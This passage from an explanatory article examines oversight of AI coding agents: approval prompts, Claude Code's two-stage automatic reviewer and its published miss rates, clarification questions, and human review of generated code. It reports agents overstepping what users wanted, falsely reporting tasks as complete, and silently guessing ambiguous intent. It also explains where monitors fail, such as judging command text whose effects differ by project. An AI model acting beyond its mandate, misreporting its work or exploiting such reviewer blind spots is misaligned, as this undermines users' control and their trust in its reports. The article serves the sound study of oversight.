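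Chance could easily produce a gap that small, and a session of about 11 minutes is too short for fatigue to set in, so the experiment could not show the main benefit of asking for approval less often. Some of the actions also looked helpful. Most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had requested one. The prompts described each action neutrally. Pointing out that the user had not asked for the action might have worked better, but Yan did not test this.

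Participants in another experimental group set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then prompted them about an excessive action, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

### Automatic review and what it misses

Claude Code's automatic review lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project. Anthropic explains that most other actions go to a second model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot influence the decision. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check then reconsiders them. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After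 three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The two stages trade off false alarms against misses. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the slower check cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

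| What the reviewer had to catch | Share missed | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of Claude Code going too far | 17% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Anthropic |
| Artificial cases of Codex going too far | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

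All the figures in the table come from companies that sell the agents. Academic tests have been less favourable, although they use tasks chosen to be dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing review systems and found harmful outcomes in 14.8% to 21.2% of the tasks in one benchmark. These systems judge the text of a command, which is a weakness because a command like "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on instructions in a separate file. Harmful outcomes fell to 6.7% when the reviewer first ran each command in a sandbox and examined its effects. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested Claude Code's reviewer with requests that left the target or scope of an action unclear.

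Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, possibly to suit the task. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurs overall.

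Whether automatic review is an improvement depends on how carefully the person would otherwise have checked. If 20 of 10,000 actions needing a decision were dangerous, a person who caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, like the paid testers, would let 17 through. The automatic reviewer, which misses 17%, would let about three through. Someone who read every prompt and caught 95% would let one through, but few people could keep that up for 10,000 prompts. Anthropic similarly says automatic review is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

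In this example the reviewer would block about 40 harmless actions along with the 17 dangerous ones. Roughly 3 in 10 blocks would be justified, whereas only 1 in 500 manual prompts concerned a real danger, so a block deserves the user's full attention. The three dangerous actions the reviewer missed would run without a prompt, so the lack of a prompt doesn't prove that an action is safe, just as an unmarked mammogram doesn't prove that a patient has no cancer.

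The user also gets very little practice. In the sample of 10,000 Codex actions, the reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of them, and only three reached the user. Someone who sees so few prompts will hardly notice if the reviewer gets worse. Regular checks of a random sample of approved actions would help, as with AI filters for security alerts, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so they have to recognise such a change before the agent makes it.

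### Questions when the instructions are unclear

An agent that stops because it cannot tell what the user wants gives a no-recommendation signal. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Agents often guess instead. In *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how agents handle ambiguous requests, the most common failure in single-turn tasks was to assume a likely meaning without saying so. For example, an agent might take "clean up" the data to mean deleting every incomplete row. The user then receives code that runs, with no sign that the agent chose one of several possible meanings.

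However, more questions are not necessarily better. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for people with different needs. Of the 609 questions these agents asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% concerned no requirement at all. If each question takes three minutes of the user's time, including the interruption, the user spends between 12 and 13 minutes for each useful question. That is worthwhile if a wrong guess would waste an afternoon, but not if it would only change the colour of a button.

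Good questions improve results, up to a point. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews benchmarks in which clarification recovered part of the performance lost to vague instructions. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that asking questions mainly helps agents complete more tasks and does little to stop them violating constraints. So if a programmer forgets to tell the agent to leave the customer database alone, the agent's questions can't be relied on to bring it up. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that too many questions can waste effort, and that irrelevant answers can cancel out the benefit of useful ones.

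Developers have some control over how often an agent asks for clarification. In *AM-Bench*, the software around the model affected this rate more than the model did. The rate was 26.6% with one program and between 8.5% and 10.7% with the others. *CONTRA* (2026) proposes asking only questions whose answers would change what the code does. Its method did better than three others when each could ask at most five questions. That limit is an attention budget, similar to the one in the 2021 grid competition.

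Several of these tests replace the user with a language model, which doesn't tire as a person would. They can show that an answer improved the code, but not whether a real programmer would still answer carefully after twenty questions in a day.

### Errors in the finished code

Checking an agent's actions and checking its code are separate habits. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. About half of the developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount agents produce. 41% often saw agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. Such a false all-clear could lead to an omission error if the programmer does not look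 further.

There is less experimental evidence on how many of these errors programmers catch. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Salerno and colleagues tracked the eyes of people reviewing four files of code. Humans had written all of the code, but some of it was labelled as AI-generated. They report that reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer but did not examine it more thoroughly. The experiment tested the effect of a label, and viewing time is a poor measure of how many errors reviewers find.

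Rejection rates are not a good substitute either. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers rejected only 10% of an agent's code changes, but they preferred improving imperfect changes to starting again. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written code. One such study could plant known faults in an agent's changes and compare how many of those faults programmers find after five correct changes and after fifty.

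Agents are writing more of the code. Among the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, the share in which the agent wrote practically all of the code that users saved to their projects rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% within eight months. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it themselves and 0.15 where they shared the work with the agent. Some of the gap may be due to differences in the kinds of project.

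Users also kept more of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything (65%) than when they shared the work (56%). Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. Users who left nearly everything to the agent objected to its work about as often as other users did, so they were not simply passive. But they could object only to the faults they noticed, and a security weakness usually does not stop a program from working.
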